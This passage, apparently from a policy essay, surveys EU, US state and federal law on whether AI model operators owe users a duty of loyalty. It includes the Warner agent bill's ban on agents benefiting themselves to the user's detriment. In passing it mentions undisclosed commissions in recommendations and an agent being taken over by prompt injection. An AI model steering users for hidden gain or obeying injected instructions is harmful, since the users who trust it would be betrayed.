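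This protects confidences fairly well, but it doesn't impose a duty of loyalty. An operator may use ordinary personal data for its own "legitimate interests" unless the user's interests or rights override them. A fiduciary would have to put the user's interests first.

Other EU laws cover parts of the gap. Consumer law bans sellers and platforms from hiding paid rankings in search results, though it is less certain that a recommendation in a conversation counts as a search result. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A small undisclosed commission would probably not be harmful enough to break this ban. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

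American users have less protection, and how much they have depends on where they live. California's privacy law lets people see, correct and delete their data, stop its sale and limit some uses of sensitive information. It also requires a company's use and retention of data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. After some breaches caused by poor security, Californians can sue for roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a loss. For ten million people, that comes to at least $1 billion. But this right to sue covers only listed kinds of data, such as passwords and medical information, and a confession about drinking might not qualify.

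Maryland's privacy law goes further, limiting collection to what a company reasonably needs to provide the product a consumer has requested and banning the sale of sensitive data. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it creates no general duty of loyalty. Colorado repealed its broad AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one.

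At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so an operator that breaks its own privacy promises takes a legal risk. Genasci Smith and colleagues list FTC cases from 2024 against AI companies, but those cases concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do, not conflicts of interest.

Warner's bill comes closest to a duty of loyalty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026 and that it went to the Senate commerce committee. In the June draft, an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment or use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale, and users can't waive these protections. The firm notes that the bill doesn't settle who pays if an agent misunderstands an instruction or a prompt injection takes it over.

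The draft bill covers only agents that a user has authorised to act on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The woman's assistant would owe her loyalty if it booked a clinic for her through such a platform, but the bill would not protect her if she only told a chatbot that she was drinking again and asked what to say to her husband.
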